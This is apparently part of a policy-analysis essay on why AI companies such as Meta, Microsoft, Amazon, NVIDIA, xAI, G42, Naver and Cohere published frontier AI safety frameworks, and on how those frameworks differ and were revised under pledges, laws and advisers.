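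When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In a second reply, Google said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these supported the decision to release the update. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, and that for seven days people were using a frontier model when the only public evaluation was for Gemini 3 Pro.

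That inference is plausible but unproven. Deep Think spends extra computing on difficult problems, which could account for some of the improvement. The public evidence doesn't show whether Google ran the additional tests. If it did, it may well have done what the quoted passage requires, which is to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. If it didn't, it probably broke its commitment.

An independent auditor with access to Google's records could settle the question quickly. Auditors would be less useful in the OpenAI disputes, where the parties disagree about what the text means, and they could do little about a company that weakens a rule before it applies. AI developers still write most of their own rules. In financial auditing, which Gallagher uses as a comparison, a separate standards board overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules that companies must follow.

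## Large United States developers with weaker ties: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI all published their first rules for dangerous models in February or March 2025. Four of them had promised at Seoul to do so by the Paris summit. NVIDIA appeared as a signatory only weeks before it published. Because all five faced such similar outside pressure, the differences among their documents probably come from what each company sells, what its staff had read and whom they knew.

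### Meta

Of the five, Meta perhaps had the least in common with the AI safety community. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, publicly dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity, and anyone could download the company's best-known models. Meta's pilot work with METR is undated.

Meta began its first framework by listing catastrophes to prevent. It then described threat scenarios that could lead to each one and identified the abilities a model would need to contribute. The highest risk level, critical, applied to models that would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Meta promised to stop developing any critical model whose risk it couldn't reduce. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about the document, found this commitment as general as OpenAI's.

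Meta's framework applied only to models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Seoul commitments had also covered models that match those capabilities, but Meta left out "match", and NVIDIA later did the same. When two documents share an oddity that their common source lacks, it usually points to copying. But both companies had the same reason to want fewer models covered, so NVIDIA may have made the change independently.

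Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version in April 2026 and changed the main test. A model now reaches the high level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. The old test for a critical model was whether it could "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that it would be the essential controlling factor. If three companies' models could each guide a small group through the laboratory work for a weapon, each would be a material factor, but none would have counted as critical under the old test because the group could switch to another model.

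Meta also softened its instruction for a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference may be small, because Meta can continue only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The new version is also inconsistent about whether its baseline for risk includes rivals' models. It counts an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI, which suggests a fixed baseline that excludes those models. But it defines uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, as comparisons with a group that already has other AI models.

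Several of the additions match California's law. Meta now covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, protects employees who report violations, and plans to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that large developers must send the state such summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Meta doesn't mention the law in its change log. The EU Code of Practice covers both loss of control and harmful manipulation. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code, added only loss of control to its list of dangers. Microsoft and xAI both signed the Code's safety chapter. Microsoft added both dangers, and xAI, which had covered loss of control since its first draft, added manipulation.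 Coercion explains this difference better than imitation does, because all three companies could read the Code.

Other additions come from the AI safety community's vocabulary. Meta now promises "preparedness reports" and a "model spec", names that OpenAI had already used for its framework and for its description of how models should behave. It also plans safety cases and tests of whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated. Responsibility lies with a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. Alexandr Wang became Chief AI Officer in 2025, when Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, the data company he had founded. The new framework's tests include MASK, which Scale AI developed with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety to measure whether a model lies under pressure. Wang's arrival may well explain part of the second version, though not why Meta published a framework in the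 first place.

Meta replaced "Stop" six weeks after Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment, but it didn't adopt the most distinctive feature of Anthropic's rewrite, the separation of company plans from recommendations to the industry.

Meta kept its documentation poorly under the first framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Meta hadn't updated the system card for its Llama 4 Maverick model to reflect changes. The second framework gives outsiders more to check. For example, Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests are complete. This test is fairly sensitive, because a model that succeeded on only 13% of individual attempts would reach the 75% threshold if attempts were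 independent and equally difficult (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%).

The example standard for biological safeguards is much looser. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's ties are weak only if one leaves out its partnership with OpenAI. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27% of the company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Through the companies' Deployment Safety Board, Microsoft's staff were helping to run something like a safety framework well before Microsoft had its own.

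Microsoft grades a model as low, medium, high or critical for each danger, first without safeguards and then with them. It may release the model only if the second grade is low or medium. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had the same four levels, two rounds of grading and limit on release. Both companies' frameworks also refer to a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft almost certainly took this design from OpenAI, either from the published framework or from their work together. Microsoft itself traces its framework to the Seoul commitments, which may explain why it published one.

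OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in April 2025, but Microsoft's revision of February 2026 still has all four levels. If Microsoft were continually imitating OpenAI, it would probably have dropped them too. Its staff seem to have adopted the design once and maintained it themselves since.

The screening before the grading is more original. Microsoft first tests general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and only models that perform at the frontier go on to tests for dangerous abilities. It uses only general tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every good model passes can't pick out the leaders. This screening suits a company that builds and adapts many models, most of them small.

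Microsoft also runs these first tests when it adapts another company's model, if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much went into the original, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Light changes to an OpenAI model that Microsoft resells would apparently fall below this limit, so customers would depend on OpenAI's framework.

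Microsoft is unusually open about outside pressure in its 2026 change log. It ties the revision to the EU Code, California's act and New York's RAISE Act, and says it aligned the framework's scope and update schedule with regulation. It also added harmful manipulation and loss of control as dangers, but it defines no levels for them and says only that it is researching how to evaluate them. The other three dangers each have four defined levels. Legal pressure therefore led Microsoft to list the new dangers before it had defined levels for them, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected, though it may simply need more time because both are hard to measure.

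Microsoft's framework refers to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as guidance. The report describes "enabling capability thresholds", a term very close to the "enabling capabilities" in Meta's framework. Since Meta and Microsoft both belong to the Forum, its reports may record practices its members already had as much as they shape them.

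Microsoft promised to reconsider its framework at least once a year, which is the promise outsiders can most easily check, and it published its revision on schedule. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. Microsoft can keep or break that promise only once it has a model at the high or critical risk level that its safeguards don't make safe enough.

### Amazon

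Amazon's term for its limits, "Critical Capability Thresholds", differs by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Both terms refer to abilities that could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. But Anthropic already used "Capability Thresholds", so Amazon could also have combined the two rivals' terms.

The content of Amazon's framework doesn't show where its list of dangers came from either. Amazon sets one threshold for each of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR lists the same three for Anthropic's 2025 policy, while Google DeepMind's later list also includes manipulation and misalignment. METR's own list of the most common dangers is nearly identical to Amazon's, so Amazon's staff could have found these three in several places.

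The notes to Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cite a Frontier Model Forum paper for two kinds of test. A "maximal capability evaluation" looks for the most a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" checks whether the protections work. Amazon also presents the framework as consistent with its Seoul pledge and thanks METR for feedback during drafting.

The acknowledgement shows that Amazon and METR were in contact before Amazon published its framework, but not what METR advised or whether Amazon followed the advice. Amazon did not commit to halting development, although METR's original proposal centered on pausing. Still, Amazon was less isolated from the AI safety community than its founders and products would suggest.

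Much of the rest of Amazon's framework describes security practices the company already had, such as background checks, encryption hardware and controls on who may enter its data centers. These practices may protect a model very well, but a cloud company can write this part of a safety framework without changing what it does, so it is weak evidence of a response to AI risk.

Amazon has applied the framework to particular models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* covers all three dangers, and the company later published a similar evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, which combined automated tests, attacks by experts and uplift studies. Amazon released both models. These reports make pure decoupling unlikely, since somebody had to design and run the tests. They are weaker evidence of what Amazon would do if a model crossed a threshold and the company had to delay its release.

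Amazon now also uses the framework to answer governments. When asked how it classifies AI risks in its report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company referred to the same thresholds. But new official lists of dangers have had less visible effect on Amazon than on Microsoft. Although Amazon signed the EU Code, its evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite still covered only the original three dangers.

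eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported in July that Amazon was cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier-model effort. A more capable model would be a harder test of the framework than either of the two it has published evaluations for.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, and *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that the company isn't developing any frontier models. NVIDIA therefore can't have published the document in response to its own models approaching a dangerous ability. The pledge is a much better explanation.

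The framework describes a general method for assessing product risks. Staff first score a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score becomes the model's level. Object-recognition software scores low when it identifies items on a shop shelf, but higher when surgeons use it to track their instruments. The head of a business unit must approve a level 4 model, and an independent committee must approve a frontier model, which is level 5.

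For each hazard, staff then calculate a second score:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Each of the three factors ranges from 1 to 4, so the score lies between 1 and 64. For example, a hazard scores 3 × 4 × 1.5 = 18 if it has medium probability (3), its effects are permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and it is hard to detect but confined to one place (1 + 0.5).

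This formula works reasonably well for ordinary products but badly for catastrophes, because the severity factor doesn't include how many people are harmed. A deadly engineered epidemic that spreads gradually and does permanent harm would get 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for severity, while the instant and permanent loss of one customer's files would get 4. The document's example gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, which the formula can't produce because its two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. The example is only a template, but the error suggests that nobody had calculated the score with the published values.

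The document nonetheless draws on the AI safety community's work, citing SaferAI, the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI and GovAI researchers' work on risk thresholds in its footnotes. Simkin and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risk beside their list of dangers that frontier models might pose. That list includes persuasion, which OpenAI tracked at the time, and unlawful discrimination, which comes from NVIDIA's broader approach. NVIDIA's staff had evidently read this literature, though the citations aren't evidence that they knew its authors.

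NVIDIA's case also counts against the hypothesis that organizations come to resemble those they depend on. Most large AI developers, including the other four in this comparison, buy its chips and have limited alternatives. Yet none of the four adopted anything like NVIDIA's scoring system, perhaps because NVIDIA never demanded a framework from its customers.

NVIDIA records its assessments in model cards. The card for one of its open models describes screening the training data for child abuse material and other illegal content, restricting access to that data, and limiting use through a license. These measures are sensible for a product but have little to do with the dangers in the other companies' frameworks. Simkin and colleagues also allow staff to lower a model from level 5 to level 4 by technically restricting it to tested uses. Such restrictions are hard to enforce once customers have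 downloaded a model, and Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that downloadable models leave fewer ways to reduce risk.

### xAI

xAI has closer personal ties to the safety debate than the other four. Elon Musk cofounded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried about the dangers of AI, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023. Even *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post that attacks the company's policy, acknowledges Musk's long-standing concern.

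xAI's first document, *RMF Draft* (2025), looks like an attempt to meet a deadline. It is dated February 10, the day the Paris summit opened, so the xAI draft of February 20 was a later copy. The first draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on anything xAI was then building. xAI promised an update within three months but took about six.

Yet the draft also contains the best evidence of a personal tie in any of the five cases. One of the two tests it cited for loss of control was still unpublished, and was very probably MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the following month. xAI couldn't have copied it from a rival's framework, so someone must have told its staff about it. Hendrycks, who helped create MASK, is the obvious candidate.

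xAI (2025) adopted a final version in August, organized around malicious use and loss of control. According to the critical post, xAI had removed the draft's thresholds for evaluations. It kept two numerical conditions for releasing a model: the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK.

Numbers are easier to check than words such as "severe", but they can measure the wrong thing. A model that lied in 49% of cases would meet xAI's condition for loss of control. A model could also be honest on MASK and still be able to escape its developer's control, or lie often without being able to escape. Meta's later framework also uses MASK, with an example standard of at least 40%. If that figure is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, Meta's standard is looser than xAI's.

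The second condition for release soon became a problem for xAI. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it said the MASK results raised no serious concerns because people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. xAI would not have needed this explanation if the model had met the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework made no exception for coding models. If the model did miss the limit, xAI broke its commitment, and the breach is visible because the limit was a specific number.

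xAI did introduce some real safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Grok 4 had filters for biological and chemical weapons, along with instructions not to help with radiological or nuclear ones. But it also found that the measures named in xAI's framework didn't correspond to the threshold they were supposed to support.

Later versions of xAI's framework followed the law closely. xAI (2025) dated the next version December 31, the day before California's act took effect, and incorporated the act's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI (2026) issued a version effective June 30, about a month before the EU could begin imposing fines. It covers the Code's four dangers and follows the Code's five steps for analyzing risk in order.

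METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the EU Code, covers the same four dangers, so xAI could have worked from it instead of the Code. However, a small difference in wording suggests that xAI used the EU texts. xAI refers to harm to "society as a whole", the phrase in the AI Act, while METR's template uses "society at large". xAI's footnotes also cite the Code and not METR.

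The 2026 version of xAI's framework names no benchmarks and gives no numerical limits, though xAI had relied on numbers more than almost any other company. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without defining any, although the Code asks for measurable tiers. xAI may have given European regulators a fuller version than the public one. It may have removed the numbers to avoid making enforceable promises, or because it was embarrassed over MASK. Meta added numbers under the same Californian law, so legal pressure doesn't always make a framework vaguer.

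### What investment carried between companies

Microsoft and Amazon each put billions of dollars into a company that already had a safety framework. Microsoft's framework closely resembles OpenAI's first one. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, but Amazon's framework adopts neither Anthropic's AI Safety Levels nor its conditions for pausing development. Its terms are closer to those of Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum.

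The difference probably comes from what the partners did together. Microsoft helped decide whether OpenAI's models were ready for release, so its staff had to learn how OpenAI assessed them. Amazon held a minority stake in Anthropic, sold it computing power and offered Anthropic's models to cloud customers, none of which required Amazon to take part in Anthropic's safety decisions. Staff at the two companies may still have talked informally, and an idea borrowed from Anthropic would be hard to detect if Amazon's lawyers had fully reworded it.

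In November 2025 Microsoft and NVIDIA also agreed to invest in Anthropic. Their first frameworks came before the deal, so it could not have affected them. When Microsoft revised its framework three months later, it attributed the changes to laws and emerging industry standards, and none of the changes it listed is distinctive to Anthropic. An investment gives two companies a reason to exchange ideas, but it predicts the text of their frameworks only when their staff work together on safety.

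### How well each explanation fits

The ratings below are judgments about both the decision to publish and the content. The table has no column for the common source explanation because all five companies signed the Seoul commitments, so that explanation fits part of every document.

| Company | Coercive | Mimetic | Normative | Functional convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | **Strong.** It published a week before the Paris summit, and its 2026 additions match California's law. | **Moderate.** It uses OpenAI's names for two documents, but its approach through outcomes is its own. | **Weak in 2025, moderate in 2026.** It had few early ties, then hired a leader from Scale AI and adopted a test that company had helped make. | **Moderate.** Comparing a model with what others offer suited a company that released its models openly. |
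| Microsoft | **Strong.** It credits the Seoul pledge for the first version and three sets of rules for the second. | **Strong.** It has the levels, grading and release limit of OpenAI's first framework. | **Moderate.** Its staff reviewed models with OpenAI before it had a framework, but ties beyond that partnership are less clear. | **Weak to moderate.** The first round of general tests suits its many models, but the grading system isn't independent. |
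| Amazon | **Strong.** It cites the pledge and published at the deadline. | **Moderate.** Its main term is one word away from Google DeepMind's, but several sources could explain its content. | **Moderate.** METR commented on the draft, and the Forum supplied terms for the tests. | **Weak.** It fits the security practices, but not the date or the choice of dangers. |
| NVIDIA | **Moderate.** It published within weeks of appearing as a signatory, but wrote a document unlike the one the pledge described. | **Moderate.** It cites OpenAI for its list of dangers, but not for its method. | **Weak.** Its staff had read the community's work, which doesn't require personal ties. | **Weak for the decision, strong for the content.** It had no frontier models, and it used a method designed for its products. |
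| xAI | **Strong.** Its draft and its last two versions came at or just before a summit or legal date. | **Weak.** Little in its text comes from a particular rival. | **Strong for the draft, weak by 2026.** The draft cited an unpublished test from its adviser's organization, and the latest version names no tests. | **Weak.** The draft excluded every model that xAI was then developing. |

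## Developers with weak ties outside the United States, and signatories that published nothing

G42, in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere, in Toronto, published their safety frameworks five days apart in February 2025, but the documents have little in common. G42's contains all nine of the elements on METR's list, while Cohere's contains only four. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments and could read the same earlier frameworks. Naver, in South Korea, had published its framework almost eight months before them. In December 2025, eight other signatories still had no framework that METR would count.

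### G42

G42 is a technology group with businesses in cloud computing, health care and AI models. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42. Under an April 2024 deal, Microsoft took a minority stake, Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its main technology to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2024) said the partners also signed a binding agreement to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure and responsible development of AI. They wrote a detailed version in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

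The deal came five weeks before the Seoul summit and nearly ten months before the framework. It fits DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about dependence, because G42 needed American chips, which the US government could refuse to export. A public safety policy was a fairly easy way to look trustworthy to American officials. But G42 (2025) presented the framework as part of its commitment to the Seoul pledge, published it four days before the Paris summit, and mentioned Microsoft only in a list of partners. The agreement may explain why G42 took the pledge more seriously than some other signatories, but there is no direct evidence that it led to the framework.

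Microsoft doesn't seem to have supplied the content of G42's framework either. Microsoft's framework grades each danger from low to critical, while G42's has two four-level scales, one for safeguards on released models and one for security. The closest match is Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, which also had separate levels for deployment and security. Microsoft's influence is easier to see in G42's general AI principles, which are fairness, reliability, safety, privacy, security and inclusiveness. These appear in the same order in Microsoft's principles.

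G42 credits METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its framework's governance and risk-reduction measures. Google DeepMind had also thanked METR for its expertise, so G42 could have taken the two ladders from Google DeepMind's text or heard about them from METR. METR's help also makes it less surprising that G42's framework includes all nine elements on METR's list.

G42's framework described measures that the company had not yet put in place. G42 gave itself six months to set up its governance and basic security and to define the dangerous abilities. Its two highest security levels, as METR quotes them, have nearly the same goal of stopping state-backed thieves from stealing the weights. A company that had already worked out how to defend against such thieves would probably have distinguished the levels more clearly. However, G42 also launched a public leaderboard that tests models for risks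 in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard is good publicity, but its tests also took work to build.

For G42, the pledge best explains the date, dependence on American technology plausibly explains the eagerness, and the advisers best explain the content.

### Naver

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and Naver published its framework 27 days after signing the commitments. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework the first attempt of its kind in the country. Naver published almost eight months before the deadline, so the deadline can't explain the timing. The host government's expectations or the appeal of being first might explain it.

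Naver's testing schedule is some of the best evidence of imitation in any framework. Naver (2024) aimed to assess its most advanced models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. One month earlier, Google DeepMind had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Nothing about the dangers requires either number. Anthropic's 2023 policy also used three months, but with a fourfold increase, which suggests that Naver took the sixfold figure from Google DeepMind.

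Naver seems to have copied Google DeepMind's testing intervals without the reasoning behind them. Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, training data, computing power and better algorithms in a single measure. The company chose these intervals to match its safety margin, since it wanted a model to trigger warning tests while it was still that far from a dangerous ability. Naver applied the sixfold increase to "performance", which has no obvious unit, and suggested computing power as a rough indicator. It also had no capability thresholds from which to measure a safety margin.

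The surviving copy of Naver's framework includes later edits, since it mentions a safety center that the company founded in March 2026. But the Asia Business Daily's 2024 report and a Naver press release give the same two triggers.

Naver named Korean universities as its partners and credited no foreign safety organization. Yet it used the AI safety community's vocabulary when it defined loss of control as the "severe disempowerment of the human species". METR may also have influenced Naver's testing schedule through its advice to Google DeepMind, without any contact with Naver.

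Two years later Naver abandoned most of this. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published in July, is about services such as search and shopping assistants. It sorts risks by who might suffer (users, the wider public, or the AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and safety, economic value, or fair treatment). It no longer includes loss of control, biochemical weapons or the testing schedule. Under the first framework, staff could not deploy a system in the highest risk category, while the new one requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards.

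Naver attributes the change to its growing range of AI services, the practice of combining several models in one service, and new policies and laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Naver's category for sensitive services uses the act's definition of "high-impact" AI. The revision is therefore consistent with legal pressure and Naver's own business needs, but not with continued imitation, because Google DeepMind was adding dangers and thresholds to its framework during the same period.

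### Cohere

Cohere sells language models to banks, hospitals, governments and other large organizations. It announced its framework on the second day of the Paris summit and linked it to the Seoul commitments. In the same announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

Cohere knew what other companies had done. Its framework (Cohere, 2025) describes how they set thresholds for abilities such as help with biological weapons, and then explains why Cohere won't. Cohere argues that studies of these dangers use immature methods, overlook most of the steps between information and an attack, and don't systematically compare models with other sources such as the internet. The last objection was too strong, because OpenAI had published a trial in January 2024 that compared GPT-4 users with people who had only the internet. But the trial tested only the participants'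 plans, so the objection about missing steps still applied.

Cohere instead rates harms by their likelihood and severity in a business setting. A model that summarizes job applications in a discriminatory way rates high on both. Malware rates high or very high for severity but low for likelihood, because employers restrict what staff may do with company systems. That reasoning is sound for business customers, but Cohere also lets the public download some of its models, and no employer supervises those users.

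Cohere considers a new model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This rule suits ordinary product quality better than severe risks. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and Cohere treats a drop of one percentage point as insignificant. Five releases could lower the rate to 90% without any of them failing the test. A more capable model could also refuse as often as the old one but give much more dangerous help when it does not refuse.

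Professional norms clearly influenced Cohere, but they came from different professions. It thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. It uses a list from OWASP, an organization of software security specialists, to identify security risks, and it helped found an industry coalition on AI security. Its customers similarly wanted to know whether a model would leak data or break discrimination law. So Cohere, too, published its framework when it did because of the pledge, but its customers and advisers shaped the content.

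Cohere may still have to change the content of its framework. In September 2026, the European Commission still listed the company as a signatory of the EU Code, which calls for measurable risk tiers for the dangers that Cohere set aside. The conflict will matter in practice if Cohere has a model powerful enough for those rules to cover.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory never signed the Seoul commitments, but in 2025 it published a framework written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization that brings Chinese and foreign experts together. The laboratory's report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains the method, which considers where a model is used, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. The report covers seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation,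 uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated version under the same title in February 2026.

The wording doesn't point to one particular source. "Enabling capability", the laboratory's term for the dangerous ability, is close to terms used by Meta and the Frontier Model Forum, but it is also an obvious phrase. The list of risks is longer than in most company frameworks and overlaps heavily with the one Shevlane and colleagues drew up in 2023, which many later writers used.

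Concordia's involvement makes advisers the best explanation for the laboratory's framework, especially as the laboratory had made no pledge. But it is a research institute, and publishing work on AI risk is part of its job. The two reports assess the dangers of advanced models in general, so they are weak evidence of how strictly it treats its own models. Its framework should not be counted as the same kind of commitment as Microsoft's or Meta's.

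### The signatories that published nothing

METR's index shows what the other eight signatories had published by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The last column uses the European Commission's main list of signatories as of April 2026.

| Signatory | Home | Published instead | Signed the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | China | Nothing | No |
| IBM | United States | A summary of its existing AI governance | Yes |
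| Inflection | United States | Nothing | No |
| MiniMax | China | Nothing | No |
| Mistral | France | Nothing | Yes |
| Samsung | South Korea | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Nothing | No |
| Zhipu | China | Nothing | No |

Mistral's case is the hardest to explain by government pressure. The deadline was a summit in its home city, where journalists and ministers from around the world could notice that it had published nothing. But a pledge without penalties is effective only if somebody objects when a company breaks it, and the French government had argued in 2023 for lighter European rules on models like Mistral's. The company may have judged, correctly, that nobody important would object.

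Inflection probably published no framework because it had stopped competing to build the most capable models. Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. IBM and Samsung each offered a document about work they were already doing. Cohere did something similar, but METR counted only Cohere's document as a safety framework.

IBM and Mistral were still on the European Commission's list in September 2026. A signatory with a covered model must give its framework to the European AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Either company could therefore have a framework that outsiders can't see. A company with no public document has broken its promise to publish, but it may still have a policy.

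### Developers that never signed

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's December 2025 index lists no framework from either. The same is true of Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, and of Apple in the United States.

DeepSeek is the best evidence against functional convergence. Three weeks before the Paris summit, it released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and which anyone could download. If companies wrote frameworks when their own models approached a dangerous ability, DeepSeek would have had far more reason to write one than NVIDIA, which was building no frontier models.

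DeepSeek could also have copied a framework easily. The published ones were all online, and METR later offered its free example framework in Chinese and French as well as English. Having a framework available to copy is clearly not enough to make a company copy it.

The Chinese developers did face pressure to make safety promises, but of a different kind. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic safety commitments. China's rules for chatbots deal largely with the content they may produce for the public, so a company that wanted to satisfy its government had little reason to write about capability thresholds. Beckert described this kind of divergence, and it may also explain why Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments and then published nothing.

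### Why a study of adopters alone would mislead

Every explanation looks stronger if researchers examine only the twelve companies with frameworks. Those twelve are 60% of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but a study of them alone would make the pledge seem to account for every framework. Similarly, eleven of the twelve could have read Anthropic's policy before publishing their own, but this is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek could also have read it and did not publish frameworks.

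The problem is worse for advisers, because evidence of their work appears only when a company publishes. G42 and Amazon thanked METR when they published their frameworks, but a company that took METR's advice and published nothing would have had no occasion to do so. Suppose METR had advised ten of the twenty signatories, and six of those ten and six of the other ten had published. The advice would have made no difference to whether companies published, yet half the published frameworks could include a sincere acknowledgement of METR's help.

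Adding the eight signatories that didn't publish corrects only part of this bias. Because signing was voluntary, a fair comparison also needs developers that never signed, but it is unclear which ones to include. The share of developers with a framework would be just over half if only DeepSeek and Alibaba were added, but very small if every company that has ever trained a language model were included. A sensible rule might be to include developers whose models are at least as capable as those of the weakest signatory, but with Inflection and NVIDIA among the signatories, that threshold would be very low.

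### Comparing similar companies

Comparing companies that resemble each other in most respects avoids some of these problems.

| Pair | What they share | Main differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi, state backing, the Seoul pledge | G42 had Microsoft as an investor, and METR and SaferAI as advisers | Only G42 published |
| Naver and Samsung | South Korea, the Seoul pledge | Naver runs online services, while Samsung mostly makes devices and chips | Both published something, but METR counted only Naver's |
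| Cohere and Mistral | Young companies selling language models to businesses, the Seoul pledge | Home government; Cohere credits outside reviewers | Only Cohere published |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu | China, advanced language models | Zhipu signed the pledge, while the laboratory had a safety organization as co-author | Only the laboratory published |

The Abu Dhabi pair is the most useful comparison. The same government backs both organizations, so the UAE's general wish to look responsible can't explain why only one of them published. G42's American partner or its advisers are a more likely explanation. The Chinese pair suggests that a committed adviser can matter more than a signature, although a research institute has less to lose by publishing than a company does.

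Each pair of developers differs in more than one respect, so no comparison isolates a cause. G42 partnered with Microsoft before it published its framework, and it is unclear when METR and SaferAI began advising it. If Microsoft or an American official suggested these advisers, the partnership and the advice would be parts of the same cause.

The EU Code allows a larger comparison. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have accepted its safety chapter, including xAI, which signed only that chapter. Seven of the nine had published a framework (78%), compared with five of the other eleven (45%). A gap at least this large, in this direction, would occur by chance about one time in six. More importantly, all twelve companies with frameworks published them before the Code existed, so the Code can't have caused them to publish. Companies that were willing to publish may have been more willing to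 sign the Code later.

The Code could still provide a fairer test from now on. If Mistral and IBM publish frameworks while Zhipu and MiniMax don't, legal pressure would be a natural explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because the AI Act can also bind companies that haven't signed the Code.

The twenty signatories are enough to show that signing the pledge was neither sufficient nor necessary for publishing a framework. Eight of them published nothing, and Anthropic published its framework before the pledge existed. But the sample is too small to measure how much each influence matters, and it is easy to find patterns in it. For example, none of the three Chinese signatories published, compared with 12 of the other 17. If publishing had nothing to do with nationality, that would happen about 5% of the time. But a researcher who looks at nationality, size, products, investors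 and advisers has a good chance of finding at least one such pattern by accident.

### Why Cohere and G42 are hard to explain together

Any single-mechanism explanation has to account for both Cohere and G42. Coercion explains why they published their safety frameworks within a week of each other, but not why only G42 set thresholds for severe risks when both had promised to.

Imitation doesn't explain the difference any better. Both companies faced the same uncertainty and had the same examples, so they should have produced similar documents. Cohere may have been imitating security companies instead of AI developers, but if researchers can decide whom a company imitated after seeing its document, imitation can explain any document.

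Functional convergence seems to explain Cohere's framework, which suits its customers, but it does not explain G42's. G42's best-known language model at the time, Jais, specialized in Arabic and was nowhere near the frontier, so it did not need defenses against state-backed thieves.

Professional norms come closest to explaining these cases, if we allow that companies may draw on different professions. G42 consulted specialists in catastrophic risk and wrote about weapons and cyberattacks, while Cohere consulted specialists in security, digital rights and social harm and wrote about data leaks and discrimination. DiMaggio and Powell expected professionals to make organizations more alike because they assumed that organizations in a field would draw on the same professions. In AI, at least two groups of experts were competing to define safety, so companies that followed expert advice could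 become less alike.

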